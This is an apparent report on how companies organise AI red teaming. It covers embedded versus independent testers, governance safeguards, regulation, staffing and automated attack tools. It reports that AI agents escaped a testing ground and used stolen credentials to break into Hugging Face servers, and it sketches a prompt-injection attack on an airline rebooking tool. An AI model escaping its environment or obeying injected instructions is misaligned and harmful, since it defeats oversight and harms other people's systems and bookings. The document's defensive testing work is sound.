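Mediocrity here means fixing faults only until regulators are satisfied. One participant tested a government chatbot against a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, which left little room to look for unlisted harms. Another, who worked in e-commerce, said the company would "aim to be the second least" compliant in AI safety.

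### Outsiders felt the pressure too

The study provides little evidence against embedding. The two participants who described pressure to let the blue team win were both outsourced testers, so being outside the product team did not protect them. One had worked on the weather system. The other recalled that by the fifth day of testing, the boss was hinting that a win for the blue team would avoid trouble later. The likely reason for the pressure is that a testing firm needs its client's goodwill to win the next contract.

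In the study's most direct remark about closeness, a university researcher said that red teamers who know how the developers trained a model look for faults in that training, which makes them less creative and leads them into the defenders' trap. This may well happen, but the researcher wasn't an embedded tester describing their own work. An outside expert described the manager's advice about known attacks, and that problem came from the manager's assumption. The e-commerce company's low ambitions would have limited a red team anywhere in the organisation.

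The three engineers who also did red teaming are the study's closest examples of embedded testers. One of them tested an app that lets people virtually try on clothes and make-up. Its early results fell short of the standard for Apple's App Store, which put the team under a lot of pressure, and colleagues joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides. The engineer felt that pressure, but the joke doesn't suggest that the testing became more lenient. The same team worked out where and how to fix the faults it found.

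Ren and colleagues documented these pressures but didn't compare organisational structures or count faults, so they can't show where the pressure is worst. They recommend involving red teamers throughout development, which would have them work more closely with builders, and bringing in members of the public to counter inertia.

### Finding faults

An experiment on ordinary software gives some idea of how much it helps testers to see inside a system. In *A Controlled Experiment in Program Testing and Code Walkthroughs/Inspections* (1978), Glenford Myers gave 59 experienced professionals a short program with 15 known errors. The 16 who had only the specification found an average of 4.5 errors, and the 16 who also had the code found 5.4. The other 27 read through the code by hand in teams of three, and these teams averaged 5.7.

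The differences between the methods were small compared with the differences between individuals. The most effective approach was to pool the findings of two people who had tested the program separately.

The experiment can't settle whether embedding weakens testing. None of the testers had spent months with the program's developers, so it measured the value of access to the code but not the effects of loyalty. A language model also behaves less predictably than a short program. But the results show that experienced testers can miss about two-thirds of a program's faults. They also suggest that an insider and an outsider who test a risky system separately may together find more faults than either would alone.

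Access probably matters more for AI than it did in 1978, because some failures happen long before there is a finished product to test. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, OpenAI revealed in July that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing ground. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI development, to get information they needed for a task. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final model could not have caught this incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo evaluates AI models and wants embedded access, so it has an interest in the argument, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

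Apollo also points out that many risks depend on the procedures and controls around a model, such as whether a company's monitoring covers every place the model runs. A tester who sees only the model can't check that. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) make a similar case in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* for giving outside evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents.

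Some companies have begun to let evaluators work close to the builders while employed by another organisation. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had started receiving employee-like access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six of its staff to work inside OpenAI for four months. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that such evaluators keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings.

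The arrangements are too new to show whether the evaluators will find more faults or stay independent. They do help show that "closeness" can mean access to the builders' work or dependence on the builders. Embedded testers need only access to gain the extra knowledge claimed for them, but the fear that they will soften their reports is mostly about dependence. A company can give a tester plenty of access while limiting the builders' power over that person's pay and career. Familiarity is harder to deal with, because months of access may change how a tester thinks regardless of who pays the salary.

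### Reporting faults

Stronger evidence that dependence changes what people report comes from outside AI. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants have to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that tested a different system with 473 plants.

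The researchers chose about half the plants at random, assigned their auditors and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors then repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors could also earn more for accurate readings. Auditors under the usual system tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Those under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard.

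All of these auditors were outsiders. The experiment changed who chose them, who paid them and whether anyone checked their work. Those same conditions seem to have caused trouble for the outsourced red teamers in China. So an airline that lets its chatbot's product head hire an outside firm could get a softer report than it would from an employee the product head can't fire.

The 80% figure itself shouldn't be applied to AI red teams. The researchers changed several things at once, so it's hard to say how much each contributed. A salaried tester also has less reason to lie than an auditor competing for next year's contract. The severity of a jailbreak is partly a matter of judgement, whereas an inspector can repeat a pollution measurement.

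Even honest people's judgement can shift towards whoever they work for. In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore describe an experiment in which 139 professional auditors assessed five ambiguous accounting cases. Some imagined that the company under audit had hired them, while the others imagined working for a different company that did business with it. The first group was 30% more likely, on average, to decide that the accounts followed the rules, even though the relationship was imaginary.

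An embedded tester makes a similar judgement when deciding whether a leaked email address is an emergency or a minor bug. The tester's ties to the builders are real and may be much stronger than those in the experiment. But the experiment doesn't show which group of auditors was more accurate. A separate red team could have the opposite bias and exaggerate a minor fault, because dramatic findings help justify its budget.

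In-house testers depend on the company whether they work in a dedicated team or are embedded in a product group. Gillespie and colleagues note that they may be unable to refuse a request to test something, and that corporate norms or non-disclosure agreements may stop them raising concerns in public.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The limits on what employees may tell outsiders became the subject of a public dispute in October 2026, after OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni from its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes Wang as a programme manager on the safety team. None of the three was a red teamer in the narrow sense,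 although Balesni's work included testing whether models were misaligned.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". According to ABC News, the company said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader told staff that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. Forlini reported that, as of 9 October, OpenAI had not disclosed its specific reasons.

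The three researchers dispute this account. Korbak said he was told in a conversation, with nothing in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. According to NPR, Balesni was told that the company had lost trust because of too much contact with outside safety organisations. Balesni denies sharing any of OpenAI's intellectual property. METR declined to comment on the firings.

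Wang's case concerned an executive's email account. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that Wang had permission to use the account for recruiting, and that the IT department failed to remove the access when Wang later asked. They say Wang then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, they also say that internal policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time".

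Even if OpenAI's account is correct, the case shows a limit to managerial independence, the freedom to report without the builders' approval. OpenAI set the rules on sharing information, investigated the alleged breaches and decided the penalty. Companies need some rules of this kind to protect their secrets. But the rules leave an employee who reports to outsiders dependent on senior management's view of what communication is permitted, even if the employee has a separate reporting line within the company.

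The public record cannot show whether OpenAI punished the three for their safety work. It also offers little evidence on whether embedded testers are less independent than separate ones, since the three worked on safety and alignment and the dispute was mainly about information rather than pressure from a product team. The dismissals are not known to have suppressed any finding. METR had published its detailed report on the Hugging Face incident in late August, more than a month before the dismissals.

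The three say the firings have made their former colleagues afraid to speak. That is plausible, but they are one side in the dispute, and nobody has published figures on whether staff raised fewer concerns afterwards.

They also feared that OpenAI would stop working with outside auditors or restrict their access. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four independent assessors, so outside assessment has continued. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which would at least let readers see whether its access was too narrow.

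### Getting faults fixed

There is less evidence on whether builders fix more faults when a colleague reports them, and some of it comes from research on dissent. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared discussion groups in which one member sincerely disagreed with groups in which one was assigned to play devil's advocate. They tested three versions of the assigned role, including one in which the advocate actually held the view they argued for. Sincere dissent led groups to more and better solutions than any of the three.

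Every red teamer is to some extent an assigned critic, so builders may discount a warning because giving warnings is the tester's job. An embedded tester may have an advantage, because an objection to letting the rebooking tool cancel tickets may sound more sincere from someone who has spent months helping to build it than in a central team's report.

That advantage probably matters most in early arguments about design. Later, a red teamer can show the builders a working attack, which a devil's advocate in a discussion group doesn't have. If the airline's chatbot reveals a stranger's booking, the builders can repeat the attack themselves, so they don't need to believe that the tester is sincere.

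The Gujarat experiment suggests that honest reporting can lead to repairs even without trust. Plants under the reformed audits cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, probably because their owners expected the regulator to see accurate readings and act on them. In a company, a red team's report will have a similar effect only if it reaches someone who can make the builders respond.

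In the interviews in China, the weather system's defenders couldn't fix its architecture, however clearly the outsourced testers had demonstrated the fault. An engineer who also red-teamed a psychological therapy app described a quick response to a different kind of problem. When a test user showed signs of distress, the team offered to talk in person and arranged for a counsellor to follow up. It helped that the people running the tests already worked with counselling institutions, but one anecdote can't show that insiders usually get problems fixed faster.

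### The missing test

An experiment could answer much of this by having embedded and separate teams attack the same systems, with known faults planted in them. It might work as follows:

1. Organisers from outside both teams plant faults in test copies of several AI systems and keep a sealed list. They include faults that favour different kinds of knowledge. In the airline's systems, these might be a complaint that can carry hidden instructions, a tool with too many permissions and an out-of-date refund rule.
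2. For each system, its own embedded testers attack one copy and a separate team attacks another. The teams have similar experience and the same number of hours, but each keeps the knowledge and access that its position normally brings.
3. Software records every attack. The organisers check the recordings against the sealed list to count the faults each team found, then read the teams' reports to see which faults they included and how serious they said each one was.
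4. The organisers draw lots to decide which team's report the builders of each system receive. After a fixed period, they replay the attacks many times to count the repairs. They also make sure that no planted fault reaches the public.

Comparing the recordings with the reports would be the most informative part. If a recording showed an embedded tester triggering a leak that the report left out, the organisers would know that the problem was reporting, which better attack training wouldn't solve. But testers who know they are being recorded may report more honestly than usual, so the experiment would probably underestimate how much they soften their reports.

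The embedded testers would need to have worked with the builders for months, and the products would need real launch dates. A weekend exercise among strangers would test the testers' skill but create very little loyalty or pressure. The teams would also find faults that nobody had planted. The organisers should count these separately, because they can't know how many exist.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. If embedded testers found 60% of the planted faults and separate testers found 40%, the organisers would need about 97 faults for each arrangement, or roughly ten systems with ten faults each. If the rates were 60% and 50%, they would need about 390 for each. Both figures assume an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They are minimums, because one weak tester could miss all ten faults in a system and make the results less reliable.

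The airline has only three systems, so with ten faults in each, it could reliably detect only a gap of about 36 percentage points. Several companies could pool their results, or a very large one could run the experiment alone. Microsoft, which already uses both central and product-team testers, would have plenty of systems to choose from.

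## The governance an embedded team needs

Until someone runs that experiment, a company with embedded testers should plan for the kind of pressure that red teamers in China described. If the airline places a red teamer in the group building its rebooking tool, the head of that product would normally decide what the tester attacks, what the tester earns and who reads the results. Most of the safeguards take one of those decisions away from the product head.

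### Six safeguards and the failures they prevent

A written charter prevents arguments about the tester's job in the week of a launch. Without one, the product head can honestly say that nobody agreed to attacks on the payment system, or that "red teaming" only meant checking for rude replies. The charter lists the systems the tester may attack, the limits on those attacks (Google's rules of engagement are a good model), who receives the reports, and what happens when the tester and the product head disagree. An executive above the product head should issue and sign it, so that the product head can't withdraw it.

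A second reporting line stops a finding from stalling with the person it embarrasses. The tester works with the product head every day but also has a manager outside the product team, such as the head of security, who receives every report when the product head does. The tester and the outside manager should meet every couple of weeks, even when nothing is wrong. If they talk only in a crisis, every contact looks like a complaint, and a tester who has to get along with colleagues will delay getting in touch.

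The outside manager should also write the tester's appraisal and decide on raises, with the product head's opinion as one input. Bonuses also need care. If everyone in the rebooking group gets a bonus for launching by June, a tester who finds a serious fault in May loses money by reporting it. Paying testers for each finding would instead reward them for splitting one fault into five.

A protected budget guards against cuts that look harmless. Repeated attacks on an AI system cost money, so a group that has overspent might reduce 300 runs to 30 without refusing any test. For an attack that works once in 100 tries on average, that lowers the chance of seeing it succeed at least once from 95% to 26%. The budget should also cover the tester's time, or the product head can use up that time by asking for help with unfinished features.

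Testers also need the right to choose their targets, since a product head under pressure will tend to offer the parts that already work. The product head can suggest targets and can ask the tester to postpone an attack that might disrupt real bookings. A refusal should go in writing to the outside manager.

The last safeguard is to base the launch review on tests by someone who did not help design what is being tested. This is awkward for embedded testers because helping with the design is one of their main advantages. A tester who suggested a filter should still attack it as early as possible, but will probably try the attacks it was meant to stop and may not think of others. The airline could have its chatbot and rebooking testers check each other's designs. An engineer who both builds and attacks a product needs someone else to test almost all of it.

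### Adapting the Japanese division of roles

The Japan AI Safety Institute's voluntary guide, which assigns each task in an operation to a role, is a useful starting point. But it gives the product's manager more control than is safe when the tester also works for that manager, so the right-hand column below lists suggested changes for an embedded tester.

| Role | Tasks in the guide | Change for an embedded tester |
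|---|---|---|
| Attack planner | Plans and carries out the attacks and drafts the report, independently of the product's manager | Add an outside manager, who makes that independence real |
| Product's manager | Supplies system information and a test environment, allocates the budget, writes the final report and plans repairs | Move the budget elsewhere, and let this manager comment on the tester's report but not rewrite it |
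| Subject experts and data scientists | Help work out what could go wrong and help prepare the final report | Let the tester choose them |
| Senior management | Decides whether to hold the exercise, approves the improvement plan and sees the final report "if necessary" | Send every critical finding to them automatically |
| Company-wide risk staff | Help judge the harm to the business, where needed | Have them own the severity scale and the register of findings |

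Before attacking, the guide's testers agree on an escalation procedure that sets out whom to alert, what would make them stop the exercise and how they would assess any damage. This helps an embedded tester even more than a visiting one. When the procedure already requires a call to the head of security, the tester doesn't have to choose between following the rules and staying on good terms with the product head.

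### From a finding to a decision

Every finding goes into a register that the product team can read and comment on but not edit. An entry contains the saved attack, the number of tries and successes, the severity, the person responsible for the repair, the deadline and the result of the retest. Only the risk staff can lower a rating or close an entry, and the register keeps a history of every change. Otherwise a serious fault can disappear when someone tidies up old tasks. The register also needs protection from the rest of the company because it contains working attacks. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends strict security for red-team reports for the same reason.

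A common severity scale for all of the airline's products might look like this:

| Severity | Example | Who hears, and when | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | An outsider can change a stranger's ticket | The outside manager and a senior executive, the same day | Before launch; in a live product, switch off the function within a day |
| High | The tool shows one passenger another's travel dates | The outside manager, the same day | Before launch, or 14 days in a live product |
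| Medium | The tool quotes the wrong fee, which staff correct before charging it | Risk staff, weekly | 60 days |
| Low | The tool gives a confusing but harmless answer | Risk staff, monthly | The next planned update |

An attack's rating should depend on how often it would succeed over a realistic number of attempts. A common mistake is to lower the rating because the attack usually fails, as would make sense for an accident.

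When a deadline passes, the register should notify the next person up without waiting for the tester to complain. This makes it less awkward to go over the product head. It also escalates faults that everyone agrees are serious but nobody has time to fix, which is the more common case.

Launch reviewers should read the register itself, because a product team's summary can leave things out. The tester or the outside manager should attend the review and be able to speak. An open critical or high finding should block the launch unless a named executive above the product head signs a risk acceptance. This is better than giving the tester a veto, which would make one fairly junior employee responsible for a decision worth millions and invite the pressure that the other safeguards are meant to reduce.

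The acceptance should describe the fault, who it could harm, what temporary protection is in place, why the company is releasing anyway, and when the acceptance expires. Without an expiry date, a decision to tolerate a fault for a month can last for years. The product head shouldn't sign, because the product group gets the credit for an early launch while passengers bear most of the risk.

Large AI developers send some comparable decisions to senior bodies, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that compares their safety practices. At Google DeepMind, bodies such as the AGI Safety Council review the response when a model reaches an alert threshold. Anthropic takes such decisions to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust before proceeding. An airline doesn't need a council, but it needs to know in advance who has the authority to sign off.

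### A serious finding three days before launch

In this invented example, an airline plans to launch its rebooking tool on Friday. On Tuesday the embedded tester pastes a fake note from airport staff into the chat, with an instruction to free a seat on a full flight by moving another passenger to the next day. An attacker would need only that passenger's booking reference, which people sometimes reveal by posting photos of their boarding passes.

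The tool obeys in 6 of 40 tries on test bookings, or 15%. With so few tries, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 30%. At 15%, someone who tries five times has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once.

| When | Without the safeguards | With the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | The tester tells the product head, who asks for more evidence and puts the fault in the team's own task list. | The tester enters the fault in the register as critical. The head of security and the chief operating officer hear that evening. |
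| Wednesday | The product head notes that the attack usually fails and changes the rating to medium. The tester has an appraisal next month and doesn't object. | The product head argues for a medium rating in a comment. The chatbot team's tester repeats the attack and succeeds in 5 of 40 tries, so the risk staff keep the critical rating. |
| Thursday | The launch review sees a slide that reads "red teaming complete, no critical issues open". | Engineers remove the tool's power to change bookings. It can now only propose a change for an airline employee to approve. The chatbot tester replays the attack and confirms that no booking changes. |
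| Friday | The full tool launches. | The launch review sees the entry and the retest. The chief operating officer accepts, for 30 days, the risk that a hurried employee approves a false request, and the limited tool launches. |
| Next month | Someone closes the task while clearing old ones. A passenger arrives at the gate and finds that the airline has given the seat away. | Engineers make the booking system reject any change to a ticket that doesn't belong to the logged-in passenger. The chatbot tester repeats the attack 300 times without success, and the risk staff close the entry. |

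Nobody in the middle column has to lie, because the product head is right that the attack usually fails and the slide is accurate once the rating is medium. The two versions differ mainly on Wednesday, when the product head can change the rating in one but only comment on it in the other.

Even when the safeguards work, airline staff spend a month approving changes by hand, and the full tool is late. If the chief operating officer had accepted the risk of launching the full tool, passengers would have been no safer, but the company would have known who made the decision and what that person knew at the time. The safeguards also did not reveal the fault earlier, when the team was deciding whether the tool should be able to change bookings.

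### NIST's framework and the EU code

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework sets the loosest standard for people who test their own employer's systems. It calls for regular assessments to involve internal experts who were not "front-line developers" of the system, independent assessors, or both. The framework, which NIST released on 26 January 2023, is voluntary (Winters and Fergusson, *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, 2023).

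A red teamer who sits with the rebooking group but writes none of the tool's code would appear to meet that wording, while an engineer who builds the tool four days a week and attacks it on the fifth would not. The wording doesn't specify who pays the expert or decides on their promotion, so a company could follow it and still leave them heavily dependent on the product head.

The European Commission (2025) published a more detailed code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Its safety chapter requires evaluation teams to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk they are testing, and requires companies to give them enough access, information, time, computing power and staff. It gives at least 20 business days as an example of appropriate time for most evaluations of systemic risks, meaning the large-scale dangers of the most advanced models. A team that first sees a model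 three days before launch would have far less time than this.

The code is less strict about where evaluators sit. It doesn't require internal evaluators to work outside the development team. Sufficient independence for staff who assess risk appears only as one example of a healthy risk culture. Stronger separation comes higher up, in the conditions under which a company can presume that it has allocated responsibility properly:

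- A board committee or another independent body oversees how the company manages systemic risk.
- Executives in charge of research or products own the risks that their work creates.
- A different executive monitors how the company manages those risks, and must not also run research or product development.
- An internal audit function or its equivalent, with outside help where appropriate, tells the board whether the whole process is adequate.

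An executive with a combined post, such as OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, couldn't fill the monitoring role, but the company could give that role to someone else. An embedded tester can't replace internal audit either. A sensible adaptation for the airline would be to have auditors check a sample of closed findings each year and judge whether the evidence justified closing them.

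Very few companies have to consider these provisions. The code is voluntary, and its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models. Its drafters wrote on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to those obligations. According to CSET, signatories get more legal certainty and less paperwork than providers that prove compliance in other ways.

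The legal duties behind the code are mandatory for those providers whether or not they sign. They took effect on 2 August 2025 (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The Commission's AI Office can enforce them from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for models that already existed when the duties took effect. An airline that only builds a chatbot on someone else's model would not normally fall under the safety chapter.

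### Stricter rules for banks and insurers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has been binding on financial companies since 17 January 2025 (ECB, 2025). It covers computer systems in general rather than AI specifically, but an EU insurer whose AI assistant supports a critical function, such as claims handling, would still have to include the assistant in its testing.

The European Union's *Article 24 General requirements for the performance of digital operational resilience testing* (2022) sets the basic standard. Testers must be independent, but they can be employees. If they are, the company must give them enough resources and avoid conflicts of interest while they design and carry out the test. The company must also rank and fix every problem they find and check that the repairs are complete. Only microenterprises, the smallest firms, are exempt.

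It isn't obvious whether an embedded tester counts as independent. Someone asked EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions authority, whether a company's own penetration tester could test the sales team's system if the tester had no job in sales (*DORA 100*, 2024). EIOPA rejected the question, saying the regulation already answered it. The Dutch financial markets regulator, the AFM, has since said, more usefully, that internal testers must have no "vested interest in the results". The tester in the question would probably meet that requirement, but one who gets a bonus when the product launches, or who designed the defences, would have trouble meeting it.

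DORA sets much stricter rules for threat-led penetration testing, in which testers imitate real attackers against a company's live systems. These rules apply mainly to large or systemically important firms, including major banks, stock exchanges and the biggest insurers. An earlier EU framework for such tests allowed only outside testers, according to the EU financial supervisors' *Approach on the use of internal testers* (ESAs, 2023). DORA lets companies use their own staff under certain conditions.

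Under the European Union's *Article 27 Requirements for testers for the carrying out of TLPT* (2022), a regulator must approve the use of internal testers and verify that they have dedicated resources. Intelligence about likely attackers must come from outside the company. Detailed EU rules adopted in February 2025 also require training, a written policy on competence and conflicts of interest, and a team with a leader and at least two other members. Everyone on the team must have worked for the company or its group's technology provider for the previous 12 months, which presumably stops companies from using short-term contractors as internal testers.

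Every third test must use outside testers, and banks that the ECB classifies as significant must use them for every test. Adding one consultant to a company's own team doesn't meet this requirement, because the European Union's *Article 15 Use of internal testers* (2025) explains that a mixed team counts as internal.

This level of testing would be excessive for most AI products. The active attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks, and the Austrian regulator FMA calls the method "very resource-intensive" in *DORA*. The test must also stay secret from the defenders until it is over, and an embedded tester who shares an office with them could hardly keep that secret.

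The rules for repairs are easier to copy. After the test, the company must list each weakness with its cause, the planned repair, the staff or department responsible, and the risk of not fixing it. For less demanding tests, the FMA also expects proof that the company has fixed the weaknesses. An airline could record all of this in its register without a regulator to read it.

### Rotation and outside checks

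Rotation helps keep testers from becoming too familiar with a product. After two years with the rebooking group, the tester may no longer notice that the tool accepts as genuine anything written in the style of an airport message. Moving testers between products every 12 to 18 months brings in someone who will question this. The two testers should overlap for a couple of weeks, and the change shouldn't happen just before a launch, when an experienced tester is most useful.

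Outside checks can find what both insiders have missed. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, concludes that self-assessments and independent evaluations are both valuable, in different ways. If the airline runs one operation on the rebooking tool each quarter and follows DORA's ratio, outsiders will run one every nine months.

The outsiders should attack the tool before they read the register. If they find a serious fault that the register lists as minor, the airline learns that its ratings are too lenient. If the register omits a fault they find, the tester might have missed it or chosen not to report it, and the tester's logs may show which.

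### Protecting the testers

Employees who raise concerns need protection before there is a dispute. The charter can bar the product head from moving or dismissing a tester without the outside manager's agreement. It should also state in advance what testers may tell outside evaluators and who can approve an exception. The dismissed OpenAI researchers said the company was still developing its rules during the investigation they worked on.

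The EU code's examples of a healthy risk culture include not retaliating against people who give the authorities information they reasonably believe to be true about systemic risks. Retaliation here covers poor appraisals and a hostile workplace as well as dismissal. The wording doesn't clearly protect an employee who speaks to a private evaluator or an auditor, so a company that wants to protect those conversations should say so in its own policy. The code also suggests anonymous surveys that ask whether staff feel comfortable raising concerns, which are useful because a lack of complaints might mean that staff have no concerns or that they are afraid to raise them.

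Testers who work with violent or sexual material, or with conversations about suicide, need practical help as well. The airline's testers may seldom see such material, but someone who tests an image generator could see it every day. The company can limit the hours testers spend on it, let them hand over a subject without explaining why, and pay for counselling that is confidential from managers. The outside manager should make sure that using this help doesn't hurt a tester's appraisal. If an embedded tester works alone, the company has to name a substitute in advance who can take over.

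### What the controls cost and what a small team can manage

No published figures show how much time these controls take, so this is a rough estimate. If a tester works 220 days a year, half a day a week on the register and reports takes about 22 days. Testing another team's work takes ten more, and meetings with the outside manager take perhaps three. The total is 35 days, or 16% of the tester's time. For three testers, that is nearly half of one full-time job. The airline also has to pay for the outside manager's time, the risk staff and any outside test.

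The cost of delay is harder to estimate. A two-week slip in a launch may cost more than keeping the register for a year, so product heads resist a rule that lets a finding block a release. The airline can reduce delays by setting a high threshold for blocking and by testing early, so that fewer critical faults appear in the last week.

Small companies need a lighter version, and the EU code has a precedent for this. Large signatories would normally give a board committee the job of overseeing systemic risk, while smaller ones can give it mainly to one board member. A company with one or two embedded testers could start with these controls:

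- a one-page charter, signed by someone above the product head, that protects the tester's time and choice of targets
- an outside manager who receives every report and writes the tester's appraisal
- a register that the product team can't edit, which can be a spreadsheet with restricted permissions and a version history
- a rule that a critical finding blocks the launch unless a named executive signs an acceptance with an expiry date
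- a second person to retest critical repairs, and an outside test of the riskiest product once a year

The separate budget can wait if the charter guarantees a fixed amount of testing. Formal rotation can also wait, since two people can swap products from time to time.

When a start-up's founder runs the product, nobody in the company is senior enough to overrule the founder. A board member can then receive the reports and sign acceptances. If no board member will do this, the embedded tester's attacks are still useful, but the launch review should treat the results as the builders' own testing.

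## Choosing by size, AI maturity and risk appetite

An organisation's size limits how many testers it can pay and how separate they can be from the teams that build its AI systems. Its AI maturity determines how much there is to test, because a mature organisation runs more AI systems and depends on them more. Its risk appetite, meaning the amount of risk its leaders have agreed to accept, determines how independent the testers need to be.

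These factors often conflict. A 40-person company whose chatbot answers questions about medicines needs independent testing as much as a hospital does, but everyone there works for the founder, who also runs the product. A manufacturer with 20,000 employees can afford ten red teamers, but they will have little to do if it has only two AI tools, both for searching manuals. Another company may have plenty of money and dozens of AI tools but no list of them, because each department bought its own. A new red team there would spend its first months finding the tools.

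When size and risk appetite conflict, a company should base the independence of its testing on its risk appetite, and use its size only to decide whether to employ testers or hire them from outside. A small company that can afford neither can still reduce its risk, for example by removing a chatbot's access to customer records, which costs less than testing that access properly.

Leaders also need to state their risk appetite in terms that testers can use to plan tests. "We take safety seriously" is too vague for this. If leaders say instead that "the chatbot may sometimes get our opening hours wrong but must never show one customer another's data", testers know to focus on data leaks.

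### How many testers the work needs

A simple calculation gives a first estimate of the staff required:

yearly need in tester-weeks = systems × major releases per system × tester-weeks per test

A major release, such as a new model or tool, is one that changes what the system can do or how it is likely to behave. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK's online-safety regulator, recommends a new assessment after every major development.

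Suppose a company has 12 AI systems, each with four major releases a year, and testing a release takes one person two weeks. Testing every release would take 12 × 4 × 2 = 96 tester-weeks a year. If each tester has 30 usable weeks after holidays, training, reports and work on tools, the company needs 3.2 testers.

If only three of the systems need independent testing, that testing takes 24 weeks, or 0.8 of a full-time tester. The nine remaining product teams do the other 72 weeks of testing, at eight weeks each. Those weeks still cost money, but they are easy to overlook because testing isn't in anyone's job title. The company could hire one independent tester and use the six spare weeks to check the product teams' results, but it would need someone to fill in if that person is ill or leaves.

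The two weeks allowed for each test is the least certain figure. Ofcom estimated that an invented company's first exercise would take 143 person-days, or about 29 working weeks, to test a chatbot for one type of harm, text or images promoting eating disorders. If each of the three high-risk systems had one exercise of that size a year and two-week tests for its other three releases, independent testing would take 104 weeks of work and need 3.5 people instead of 0.8.

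That figure is probably too high for most systems. Ofcom expects the cost to fall as a company gains experience, and 50 of the 143 days are for ten technologists to run the attacks for a week. But the gap is large enough that a company should time its first test before hiring anyone based on this formula.

### What automated testing changes

Automation saves the most time on repeat tests. Suppose the company with 12 systems still spends two weeks on each system's first test of the year, but replaying saved attacks cuts each of the other three to half a week. The total falls from 96 weeks to 42. If maintaining the automated tests takes ten weeks, the total is 52, which requires 1.7 people instead of 3.2. The saving disappears for any release that adds something the saved attacks don't cover, such as permission to issue refunds.

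Evidence from 2026 supports a large time saving, although nobody has measured it well. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an AI agent that plans and runs attacks for a human tester. In about three hours, the agent made 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout model, using 7,727 trials. The tester only described the goals and reviewed the results. All three researchers work for Dreadnode, which makes the agent, and they did not compare it with expert testers. They acknowledge that the test was narrow and that a full assessment takes days.

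Their results show why a person still has to read the output. They report a success rate of 85%, which matches the 573 "findings" from 674 attacks. But they list only 401 full jailbreaks and 20 partial ones, or 62% of the attacks. The other 152 findings match the number that the tool rated low in severity, so it appears to have counted refusals as successes.

Other researchers have found similar problems with automated judges, the programs that decide whether an attack worked. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) studied Garak, a popular open-source scanner whose built-in judges mostly match set words and patterns. They had a language model judge the same replies, and its verdicts differed from Garak's on more than 5% of replies in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six. Reported success rates could vary by up to 33% in either direction depending on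 the judge.

Using a language model as the judge doesn't reliably solve this. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked such judges against 6,442 human-labelled samples and found that they were only slightly better than chance on average and tended to overstate how often attacks succeeded. In *ARES* (2026), by contrast, three security researchers reviewed 100 exchanges and agreed with the AI judge on every reply it labelled safe and 96% of those it labelled unsafe. Accuracy evidently depends heavily on the judge and the attacks, so a company needs to test its own judge on its own product.

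Automated attackers also miss faults. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 400 runs in which AI models tried to break into a computer system with known weaknesses. Gemini Flash-Lite fully succeeded in 85% of its runs and GPT-4o-mini in 56%. Both are small models, and today's best would probably do better. Repeated runs reduce occasional misses. At its measured rate, GPT-4o-mini would have a 44% chance of failing one run but only about a 9% chance of failing three independent runs in a row. More runs won't help if the model never uses the method an attack requires. Flash-Lite, for example, never reused stolen login details on another service, so it could miss any attack that depends on doing so.

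*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) notes that manual testing is slow and expensive and can miss some kinds of attack. One person interviewed by Ofcom said reviewers often reach a "saturation point" after 20 hours of reading model output. Reviewing the 7,727 trials on Llama Scout at one minute each would take 129 hours.

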